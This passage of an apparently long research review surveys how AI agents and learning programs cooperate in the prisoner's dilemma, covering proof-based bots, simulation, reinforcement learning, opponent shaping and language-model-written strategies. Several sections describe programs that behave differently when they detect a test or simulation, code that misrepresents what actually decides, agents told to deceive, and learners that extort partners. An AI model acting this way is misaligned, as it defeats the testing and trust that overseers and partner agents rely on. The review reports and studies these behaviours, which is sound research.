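With three players, the regress returns. If each program simulates each of the two others with a probability of 99%, every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, and ten levels down there are more than 900. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary rounds have already taken place, then simulates the others only at earlier rounds, so the process has to end. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem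 for such programs, which brings back the problem of equilibrium selection.

### Proof of cooperation

FairBot uses proof instead of simulation. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

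Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, decides between them. It states that, for any statement S, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here, S is "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose the statement is provable. Then it is provable that the second program cooperates, so the first program finds that proof and cooperates.
2. In the same way, the second program finds a proof that the first cooperates, so it cooperates too.
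3. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and anyone can prove this much by reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, since the proof concerns what they do and not the text of their code. A defector can't exploit them, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects on it, as long as the logic proves only true statements. A real program can search only for proofs up to some maximum length, but LaVictoire and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

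Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect on each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. If "both defect" is provable, each program finds the proof and defects, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both defect. The table shows the results for FairBot and CupodBot, with the row program's move first in each cell.

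| | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C C | D D | C C | D C |
| **CupodBot** | C C | D D | C D | D D |

When FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their logical system and checked the proof by computer. Two designers could each intend to write a cooperative program and end up with one program exploiting the other.

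### Do different cooperative programs cooperate with one another?

Independent designers are unlikely to choose the same program, so it matters whether different programs cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022) found in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot, PrudentBot and Grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another. A fourth program, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's, also cooperates with all three. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them.

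FairBot and Grounded FairBot cooperate with each other even though one relies on proof and the other on simulation. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it is easy to prove that if FairBot cooperates, Grounded FairBot does too. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Grounded FairBot will. Together, these facts show that if Grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, then Grounded FairBot cooperates, which is the premise Löb's theorem needs.

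PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to cooperate with Grounded FairBot. It requires a proof that its partner would defect against Always Defect, but Grounded FairBot cooperates with any partner with a small probability ε. If ε is 1%, PrudentBot must accept a 99% chance of defection. If it requires 99.5%, it defects, and Grounded FairBot then cooperates only 1% of the time.

PrudentBot makes this demand so that it can exploit programs that always cooperate, which FairBot does not do. LaVictoire and colleagues see FairBot's restraint as a waste. They compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that could have made its host sicker but didn't, and point out that nobody would repay the virus by going out and infecting friends. (Whether people would be in the position of the unconditional cooperator is a separate question.)

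Compatible programs also need to become common, because Always Defect against Always Defect remains a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs, including FairBot, CupodBot, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found three groups of equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate and earn 2 each. In another, both always defect and earn 0. In the third, a mixture, both cooperate 11 times out of 18 and each earns 1.5 on average.

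They then let successful programs spread through a population. Every random starting mixture they tried reached full cooperation, and when they added two more programs, 97.5% of starting mixtures did. This is some of the best evidence that cooperation can take over a population as well as remain stable. But each population started with some of every program, and no new programs could appear. Most final populations contained unconditional cooperators alongside FairBot, and those cooperators could eventually let defectors back in, as they do among Tit-for-Tat players. PrudentBot might prevent this because it exploits unconditional cooperators and so earns more than they do.

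### What the agents must be able to see

The rules differ in how much each program must see of the other. CliqueBot needs the other program's exact text. FairBot needs code that it can reason about, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Grounded FairBot must be able to run a complete copy of the other program, but does not need to analyze it.

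Superficial checks are easy to fool. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. A proof is much harder to fake because it covers everything the code does in the game. A simulation is reliable as long as the simulated program cannot tell that it is in one. If it can, it may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

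All of these methods fail if the code on display is not the code that makes the decision. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can always substitute a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, designers who each submit a single program can sustain only the equilibria of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that means mutual defection. Testing a program from outside has the same problem. A program that passes a set of tests may behave differently on other inputs, so testing deters defection only if the program cannot distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

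Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation. In another set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program an imperfect signal of which program it was facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed. They also varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how sure a program had to be, before cooperating, that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, for signals based on how similarly programs behave.

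| Confidence required | Transparency needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1 |

With 80% confidence required, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. A small loss of transparency near this threshold could therefore end cooperation.

Language models can already read a program's code and often predict whether it will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model at the time was right in 88% of cases when the programs' names were hidden. Replacing every name in the code with a random string lowered this only to 84%. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

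In a second experiment, one model wrote programs for itself and could read its opponent's previous program before each new game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones, even though agents could read their opponents' previous programs.

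### Cooperation between similar agents

Another route to cooperation requires much less information. If two agents reason in the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, so realistically they will either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, Rapoport made a similar argument in the 1960s, before he won Axelrod's tournaments with Tit-for-Tat. Hofstadter called the idea superrationality.

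Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts an example from Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter asking them to choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they cannot talk to one another. Each cooperator adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each defector adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, while a lone defector gets $43.

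The similarity does not have to be perfect. Suppose each of the other 19 people makes the same choice as a given participant with probability p. The participant's expected payoff is 38p from cooperating and 5 + 38(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperation has the higher expected payoff when p is above 43/76, or about 57%. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is better when 3p > p + 5(1 − p), so p must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

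Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory accepts it, because it judges a choice by the outcome one should expect given that choice. Causal decision theory counts only the choice's effects, so it recommends defecting, even against an exact copy, because one person's letter has no effect on anyone else's. Two agents could therefore predict each other perfectly and still differ over whether to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the dispute dates back to 1969 and remains unresolved, and they cite evidence that one common type of learning program behaves more as causal decision theory recommends.

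Software can be copied, so an AI agent is far more likely than a person to interact with a copy of itself. But two copies are similar in the relevant sense only if they reach the same decision. For example, the two agents that started their simulations at 7% and 5% could have had identical code. Oesterheld argues that superrationality matters little in most interactions on Earth, because people usually have other evidence about what others will do, so their own choice adds little evidence.

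*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* avoids the philosophical dispute by considering the designers' choice, as the work on program games does. Each designer submits a policy whose only input is a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. In the simplest version, a policy consists of a threshold. It cooperates if the measure is no higher than its threshold and defects otherwise. The measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

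| Thresholds | First policy cooperates | Second policy cooperates | First designer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 2.25 |

If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. A designer who lowers one threshold to 0.9 makes that policy defect 20% of the time, but this also makes the policies less similar, so the other policy defects 10% of the time. The designer gains 0.2 from defecting and loses 0.3 from the other policy's response. But if the temptation payoff were 5 instead of 4, the same change would raise the designer's average to 3.08, and full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

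This method could make equilibrium selection easier. For a class of symmetric games that includes this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the paper proves that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, under certain conditions on the measure of difference. That excludes the unequal arrangements that patient players can sustain in a repeated game. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the players need a credible source for the measured difference between their policies. This could be a trusted mediator, or the knowledge that both policies came from the same code base.

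The paper also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Two networks took turns adapting to each other in a more complex, one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection gave each −5. The 26 runs that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection. A network gains by cooperating with similar partners only if its partner already does the same, and a random network almost never does.

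In another 28 runs, the experimenters first trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated opponent. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect more as the difference grew. The networks cooperated almost fully by the end of this stage, but they quickly lost part of that cooperation once they began adapting to each other. In 26 of the 28 runs, the pair settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

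## Do learning programs with long horizons find cooperation?

Patient learning programs playing the same game sometimes settle into cooperation and sometimes into permanent defection. Patience can keep a cooperative strategy stable once two programs have learned it, but mutual defection is usually stable too. The outcome depends on the payoffs and on technical settings, such as how often the programs try random moves. Programs that anticipate how their partners will learn reach cooperation more reliably, though they can also use this ability to exploit simpler learners.

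### How a program learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have paid best. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the situation is usually the pair of moves made in the previous round. After each round, the program updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

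Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and "max" means the highest estimate in that situation. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor δ sets how much the future counts. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 2, the highest estimate in the new situation is 10, and α is 0.1. If δ is 0.9, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and becomes 5.6. If δ is 0, it moves a tenth of the way towards 2 and becomes 4.7.

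The program usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking at random. It has no model of its partner and never simulates what the partner will do, so researchers can use Q-learning to test what patience achieves without prediction.

### Which strategies survive learning

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived the conditions under which a strategy is a stable end point of learning. They assume that both programs follow the strategy, then calculate the long-run value of each action in each situation. If the strategy's action is strictly the best in every situation, small errors in the programs' value estimates correct themselves and the programs keep following the strategy.

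The table gives the results for the donation form of the dilemma, with benefit b and cost c, when the programs remember one round and rarely explore.

| Strategy | Stable when | With b = 3, c = 1 | With b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Always | Any δ | Any δ |
| Grim Trigger | δ > c/b | δ above 1/3 | δ above 1/2 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | δ > c/(b − c) | δ above 1/2 | Never |
| Tit-for-Tat | Never | Never | Never |
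| Always Cooperate | Never | Never | Never |

The thresholds for Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift match the classical ones for players who reason about the game. If b is at most twice c, no δ below 1 makes Win-Stay, Lose-Shift stable. With b = 2 and c = 1, defecting against it earns 2 and then 0, while cooperating earns 1 in both rounds, for a discounted total of 1 + δ, which is less than 2.

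Tit-for-Tat fails because a patient program gains more by forgiving a defection than by punishing it. A program with δ above c/b therefore learns to cooperate every time, even after a defection, while a less patient one learns to defect every time.

Exploration makes both cooperative strategies harder to sustain. If b = 3, c = 1 and the programs choose at random 10% of the time, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift needs a δ above about 0.65, and Grim Trigger needs a δ between 0.39 and 0.97. Grim Trigger has an upper limit because the programs remember only one round, so two Grim Trigger players return to cooperation if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A very patient program stuck in mutual defection therefore does better to abandon Grim Trigger and keep cooperating until its partner cooperates by accident.

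### Reputation, environment and group size

Cooperation can also pay when partners keep changing, provided that others learn how a player has behaved. In one model by Geng and colleagues, cooperating gives a player a good reputation and defecting gives it a bad one. Each player sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Cooperating only with partners who appear to be good is stable when

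δq > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a program that sees half of all reputations needs a δ above 2/3 to cooperate. If it sees a third or fewer, no δ is high enough. This result assumes that programs always defect on partners with bad reputations and learn only how to treat the others. Geng and colleagues also studied a more refined set of eight reputation systems, which don't penalise a player in good standing for refusing to help someone in bad standing. When everyone sees every reputation, all eight are stable if δ is above c/b.

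The environment can do the punishing instead. Suppose cooperation produces a benefit of b₁ in a healthy environment and a smaller benefit, b₂, in a degraded one. Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and mutual cooperation restores it. Cooperating in both conditions is stable when

δ > c/(b₁ − b₂).

If c = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1, the threshold is 1/2. If b₂ is instead 2 or more, degradation reduces future payoffs too little for any δ to be enough. Unconditional cooperation is never stable in the ordinary repeated dilemma, but it can be stable here because a defector lowers its own future payoffs even if nobody retaliates.

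Larger groups weaken this effect. In the group version, k players can each contribute to a pool, which is multiplied by r₁ in good conditions or by a smaller r₂ in bad ones and then shared equally. The chance that conditions deteriorate equals the share of players who don't contribute, and recovery requires everyone to contribute. Contributing in both conditions is stable when

k < r₁ + δ(r₁ − r₂),

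as long as δ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1. With the values that Geng and colleagues simulated, r₁ = 2.8 and r₂ = 1.2, groups of three can cooperate once δ reaches 0.625 and groups of four once it exceeds 0.75. Groups of five cannot do so at any δ, because the limit never rises above 4.4.

A harsher strategy, which contributes only in good conditions, can support much larger groups, of any size up to 18 at δ = 0.9. But, like Grim Trigger, it is fragile, because a single mistaken defection can lead to bad conditions from which the group does not recover.

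In simulations of all these settings, programs that began by defecting learned to cooperate. Pairs playing the repeated dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1 learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In the group version, cooperation emerged in small groups and became less common as group size increased. Geng and colleagues used a δ of 0.999 throughout, so the simulations show that extremely patient programs can learn to cooperate, but not how patient a program has to be.

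### When everyone faces collapse

Concern for the future has a stronger effect when defection risks a disaster that harms everybody. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) analyses a model of collective action, motivated by climate change, in which too little cooperation can make a shared system collapse. If the collapse is severe and distant enough, greater concern for the future can turn the tragedy of the commons, in which each actor does better by defecting, into a coordination problem, in which each does best by doing what the others do. Still greater concern makes cooperation the best choice whatever others do, which the paper calls a comedy of the commons.

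A simplified two-player example shows how this can happen. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each defector adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent collapse before the next round. The table shows how high δ must be for cooperation to be a player's best choice.

| Payoff per round after a collapse | If the other always cooperates | If the other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | δ above 0.87 | δ above 0.91 |
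| 0 | δ above 0.93 | Never |

In the first row, players with a δ above 0.91 no longer face a dilemma, and mutual defection stops being an equilibrium. This result is much stronger than the one from the theory of repeated games, because patient players do not have to coordinate on cooperation. In the second row, the collapse is too mild to stop even the most patient player from defecting against a defector, so two patient players can remain in mutual defection until the system collapses.

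*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* likewise identifies conditions in which even strong concern for the future does not make cooperation a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever others do). In large groups, the impact a collapse must have to change the game grows in proportion to the number of actors. The impact required per actor doesn't depend on how productive contributions are, although people usually regard that productivity as the source of the dilemma.

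### Why learners may miss a stable outcome

Always Defect is stable at every δ, so whether programs learn to cooperate in the repeated dilemma depends partly on where learning starts and how it proceeds.

Starting values can even produce cooperation that isn't in the programs' interest. Geng and colleagues studied programs that play the donation game repeatedly but don't remember earlier rounds, so defection is always the better choice. If the programs' initial estimates of each action's value are high enough and they rarely explore, they cooperate most of the time. While both are cooperating, they seldom try defection, so their estimate of its value rises slowly. When it overtakes the estimate for cooperation, both programs start defecting, their rewards fall sharply and they quickly return to cooperation. If cooperating gives the other program b = 3 points and the cooperator loses c = 1,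 this pattern occurs only when the exploration rate is below about 42%. With more exploration, the programs learn accurate estimates and only mutual defection remains.

Chance can also move programs from one stable outcome to another. Geng and colleagues' programs collect a batch of rounds before each update, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. To isolate the effect, they used a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is the best reply to cooperation and defection the best reply to defection. (The choice between Grim Trigger and Always Defect in a long repeated dilemma has the same structure.) Mutual cooperation paid 4, mutual defection 1, defecting on a cooperator 2 and cooperating with a defector 0. For a batch of B rounds, the rates of leaving each outcome are roughly proportional to

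e^(−4B/α) for cooperation and e^(−B/(16α)) for defection.

Programs therefore escape from defection far more often than they fall back into it. But both rates shrink exponentially as B grows. In the simulations, programs with large batches stayed stuck in defection and got worse results, even though averaging over more experience made their estimates more accurate.

Programs can also learn which strategy to use instead of which move to make. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues had a population choose among 100 strategies based on long-run average payoffs. The population moved from Always Defect to Tit-for-Tat and then to a generous version of Tit-for-Tat. It then cycled endlessly between three strategies, but cooperation stayed close to 100%, unlike in the evolutionary simulations where cooperation repeatedly collapsed.

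### Oases in a desert of defection

*Oases of Cooperation* (Barnett and Burden, 2022) tested two common methods of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of a table of estimates. DQN extends Q-learning, and PPO adjusts the probability of each action directly. Pairs of programs played 100-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, under many combinations of learning rate and discount factor.

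The DQN programs almost always learned to defect, and the PPO programs defected most of the time. Ending each game at a random round made no difference. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that patience fails to produce cooperation, because games were capped at 100 rounds, so backward induction still applied.

Shorter memories helped in a few cases. PPO programs that saw only the previous round learned to cooperate with a learning rate of one in a million and a δ of 0.9. With a learning rate ten times higher at the same δ, one program learned Tit-for-Tat and the other learned to defect, so both mostly defected. Barnett and Burden call the rare cooperative combinations oases. A designer could not have found them by making the programs more patient, since small changes in the learning rate destroyed cooperation.

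Training the programs against fixed opponents before they played each other had mixed effects. DQN programs that had learned to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat soon defected once they played each other. PPO programs did better after training against an opponent that played Tit-for-Tat until a random round and then always defected. They went on to cooperate in about 90% of the situations that Barnett and Burden sampled. But their behaviour no longer resembled Tit-for-Tat, and a program that cooperates so readily is easy to exploit.

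The payoffs may explain part of the contrast with Geng and colleagues' simulations. Geng and colleagues used b = 5 and c = 1, which make Win-Stay, Lose-Shift stable at any δ above 0.25. Barnett and Burden used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, under which it is not stable at any δ below 1, so their programs could not have settled on the strategy that Geng and colleagues' programs found.

### Learning programs compared with people

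*Algorithmic Cooperation* compares Q-learning programs with people in the same games. A player earned 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector, while the reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of programs for each combination of reward and δ. Training stopped when neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The programs then played 1,000 more rounds without learning.

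The table gives cooperation rates for programs that remember one round. A program tried each move in each situation purely by chance about 20 times in the standard setting and about 1,000 times in the other.

| Reward | δ | Standard programs | Programs that explore more | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 9% | 0% | 36% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 38% | 8% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.75 | under 1% | 0% | 60% |
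| 40 | 0.9 | 39% | 20% | 80% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 31% | 27% | 68% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 66% | 81% | 89% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 60% | 91% | 88% |

Patience generally increased cooperation, as the argument from foresight predicts. At a δ of 0.5, the standard programs cooperated at most 3% of the time. But people cooperated more than the standard programs in all twelve conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest at a reward of 40 and a δ of 0.75, where the programs hardly ever cooperated. At that reward, Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation from a δ of 0.4, and cooperation is risk dominant from 0.61, according to the 2023 version of the paper by Kasberger and colleagues.

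Exploration increased cooperation where δ and the reward were both high and reduced it elsewhere. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift helps explain this pattern, because it became the most common strategy among programs that explored a lot in the more favourable games. At a reward of 32, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cannot be an equilibrium at any δ, because defecting against it earns 50 and then 25, while cooperating earns 32 twice. Kasberger and colleagues describe it as an equilibrium at this reward and a δ of 0.95, but defecting is then worth 50 + 0.95 × 25, or about 74, and cooperating is worth 32 + 0.95 × 32, or about 62. With more exploration, 92% of programs in that condition learned Always Defect.

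The standard programs often learned a strategy that people never used. At a reward of 48 and a δ of 0.95, 64% of them learned to cooperate only after both players had defected. Two such programs alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 36.5 a round instead of 48. This is not an equilibrium, since either program would earn more by defecting when the other cooperates. Programs can learn this strategy when both have defected for so long that their estimates for defection fall below their estimates for cooperation. If both then try cooperating at about the same time, the higher reward reinforces the switch. The strategy was most common at the highest reward, which explains why cooperation there fell slightly as δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95.

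Giving the programs memories of two or three rounds had no consistent effect on cooperation, but changing their partners greatly reduced it. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched programs within groups of ten after each game, as they had done with people, cooperation stayed below 10% except when δ was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or more. Training also took longer in these groups, which may account for some of the difference. Most of the cooperation in the main experiment therefore came from pairs that had spent their whole training together, an advantage that programs from different companies might not have.

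### Learners that anticipate learning

Ordinary reinforcement learners treat their partners as part of the environment, even though the partners are learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a program that takes its partner's learning into account, an approach now called opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine each player's strategy, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A shaping learner instead increases

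V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

The added term, Δθ₂, is the step the partner is about to take to improve its own payoff, and η is the size of that step. Because V₂ depends on θ₁, the shaping learner can choose a strategy that leads its partner to learn something that benefits the shaping learner.

A small example shows why this can lead to reciprocity. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, only long-run averages count, and the partner cooperates with probability y in every round. The agent cooperates with probability u after the partner has cooperated and v after the partner has defected. The average payoffs are

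- agent: 3y − [uy + v(1 − y)]
- partner: 3[uy + v(1 − y)] − y.

The partner gains by cooperating more often if u − v is above 1/3. Suppose y, u and v all start at 0.5, and the partner's step size η is 0.1. The table shows how the agent's payoff changes for each unit increase in u or v.

| Type of agent | Increase in u | Increase in v |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaping learner | +0.5 | −1.5 |

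The ordinary learner reduces both probabilities until it always defects. The shaping learner rewards cooperation more and defection less, which moves it towards Tit-for-Tat. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the repeated dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up close to mutual defection, while two shaping learners mostly learned to reciprocate and scored almost as high as they would have with full cooperation.

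Shaping is the closest that learning programs come to the argument from foresight, since a shaping learner looks beyond the current game to how its partner will change. But the same ability lets it exploit its partner. In the example, an agent with u = 0.4 and v = 0 still gives its partner a reason to cooperate every time. The agent then averages 2.6 and the partner 0.2, whereas two players who always cooperate earn 2 each. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a program that treated its partner's entire course of learning as one long game learned to extort ordinary learners in the repeated dilemma, but two such programs cooperated with each other.

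The original method also assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use the method. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) showed that the resulting mistakes can stop the players from settling on stable strategies, and proposed a modified method with better guarantees of convergence.

More recent work explains how extortion can lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a mixture of ordinary and shaping learners. The shaping learners first learned to extort the ordinary ones. When two extortioners met, each pushed the other to give up more, and they ended up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* found that this can happen without a built-in model of the partner's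 learning rule. Programs trained against varied partners learned to adapt to each one during play. Adapting made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they then put on one another led to cooperation.

Shaping does not always lead to cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied shaping to programs built on language models. The shaping programs steered their partners into exploitable behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but improved the joint result in games where the players' interests were more closely aligned.

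## Do language models cooperate when their strategies compete and spread?

Language models can write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In long two-player games without mistakes, their cooperative strategies usually drive out their aggressive ones. Mistakes remove most of this advantage, and in large groups selfish strategies spread until almost everyone is worse off. Some models adjust sensibly to how likely future rounds are, but many keep to a familiar pattern even when it no longer works well.

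### How the strategies compete

Asking a language model for one move at a time can give misleading results, because models sometimes overlook patterns as simple as an opponent copying their last move. In 2025, Willis and colleagues introduced a method in which the model plans the whole game in advance.

1. **Write.** The researchers assign an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral), and the model describes a strategy that fits it.
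2. **Convert.** The model turns its description into a computer program.
3. **Play.** The programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another.
4. **Select.** Each player in a small population has one of the attitudes and draws a random strategy of that kind for every match. A Moran process then runs until everyone has the same attitude.

The method measures whether a model's cooperative strategies do better than its aggressive ones. It does not show whether the model would choose to cooperate, because the researchers assign the attitudes.

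Language models usually cooperated in the first study, which used ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated it with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of three prompts, each model wrote 75 strategies, 25 per attitude. One prompt described the game directly, another disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and rewrite its answers to the direct prompt. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each population had 12 players, and each condition was run 500 times.

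### Cooperation between pairs

If attitudes made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over the population would equal its starting share. The table compares those shares with how often each attitude took over, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

| Starting players (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Moves that go wrong | Aggressive: starting share → takeovers | Cooperative: starting share → takeovers |
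|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | None | 33% → 13% | 33% → 48% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 33% → 29% | 33% → 37% |
| 8, 2, 2 | None | 67% → 42% | 17% → 31% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 67% → 65% | 17% → 18% |

Without noise, cooperative strategies took over the population much more often than their starting share would predict, even when aggressive players outnumbered them four to one. Neutral strategies accounted for most of the other takeovers, and they also cooperated with one another nearly all the time.

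The cooperative strategies succeeded because they retaliated. Under the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated almost all the time with one another but in less than 3% of moves against aggressive strategies. They earned 3 points a round among themselves, while an aggressive strategy earned only about 1.1 against them. Tit-for-Tat won Axelrod's tournaments in the same way. The length of the matches also helped, because losing a point in the first of 1,000 rounds barely affects a strategy's score.

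In all twelve combinations, noise reduced how much more often cooperative strategies took over than aggressive ones. In the balanced populations, this lead fell from an average of 35 percentage points to 8, and in three combinations, all using Gemini models, aggressive strategies took over more often. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that strategies resembling Tit-for-Tat depend on reading their partner's moves correctly. In one combination, Claude with self-critique, cooperative strategies took over about as often with noise as without it.

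With both noise and an aggressive majority, each attitude took over about as often as its starting share would predict, so selection did little to favour any of them. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, under two of the prompts, produced aggressive takeovers clearly more often than the starting share of 67%.

Newer models were not consistently more cooperative than older ones. Under the direct prompt, without noise and with balanced populations, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 4% of runs in the original study and 2% in the new one, a negligible change. For OpenAI's models the figure fell from 14% to 2%.

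### When a model criticises its own strategies

If thinking further ahead leads to cooperation, asking a model to find the flaws in an aggressive strategy might make that strategy more cooperative. The next table compares the direct prompt with the self-critique prompt in balanced populations without noise. The middle columns give average points per round when an aggressive strategy meets a cooperative one.

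| Model | Aggressive strategy earns | Cooperative strategy earns | Aggressive takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89 → 2.82 | 1.89 → 2.77 | 2% → 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 → 2.29 | 1.24 → 1.47 | 2% → 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40 → 2.41 | 2.40 → 2.26 | 14% → 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08 → 1.43 | 1.07 → 1.34 | 2% → 4% |

Aggressive strategies became more competitive in all four models, but for different reasons. Claude's did better mainly by cooperating more. They and their cooperative partners each earned close to the 3 points a round that full cooperation yields, and two aggressive strategies earned 2.43 a round with each other instead of 1, so a population they took over would still mostly cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies instead became better at exploiting others. They gained about a point a round against cooperative partners, who gained much less.

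Self-critique had a larger effect when aggressive players started in the majority. Without noise, it raised aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% for Claude and from 24% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Self-critique can therefore make a model more cooperative or better at exploiting others, and it leaves a population less protected against strategies that began as aggressive.

### Differences between makers

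Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company behind a model predicted the results better than the model's generation did. But Google's two models still differed under the direct prompt, where aggressive strategies took over in 2% of balanced, noiseless runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each company's models converted their own strategies into code, so some of the differences may come from programming ability.

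*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this second problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for four Chinese models. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over balanced populations under the direct prompt.

| Model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
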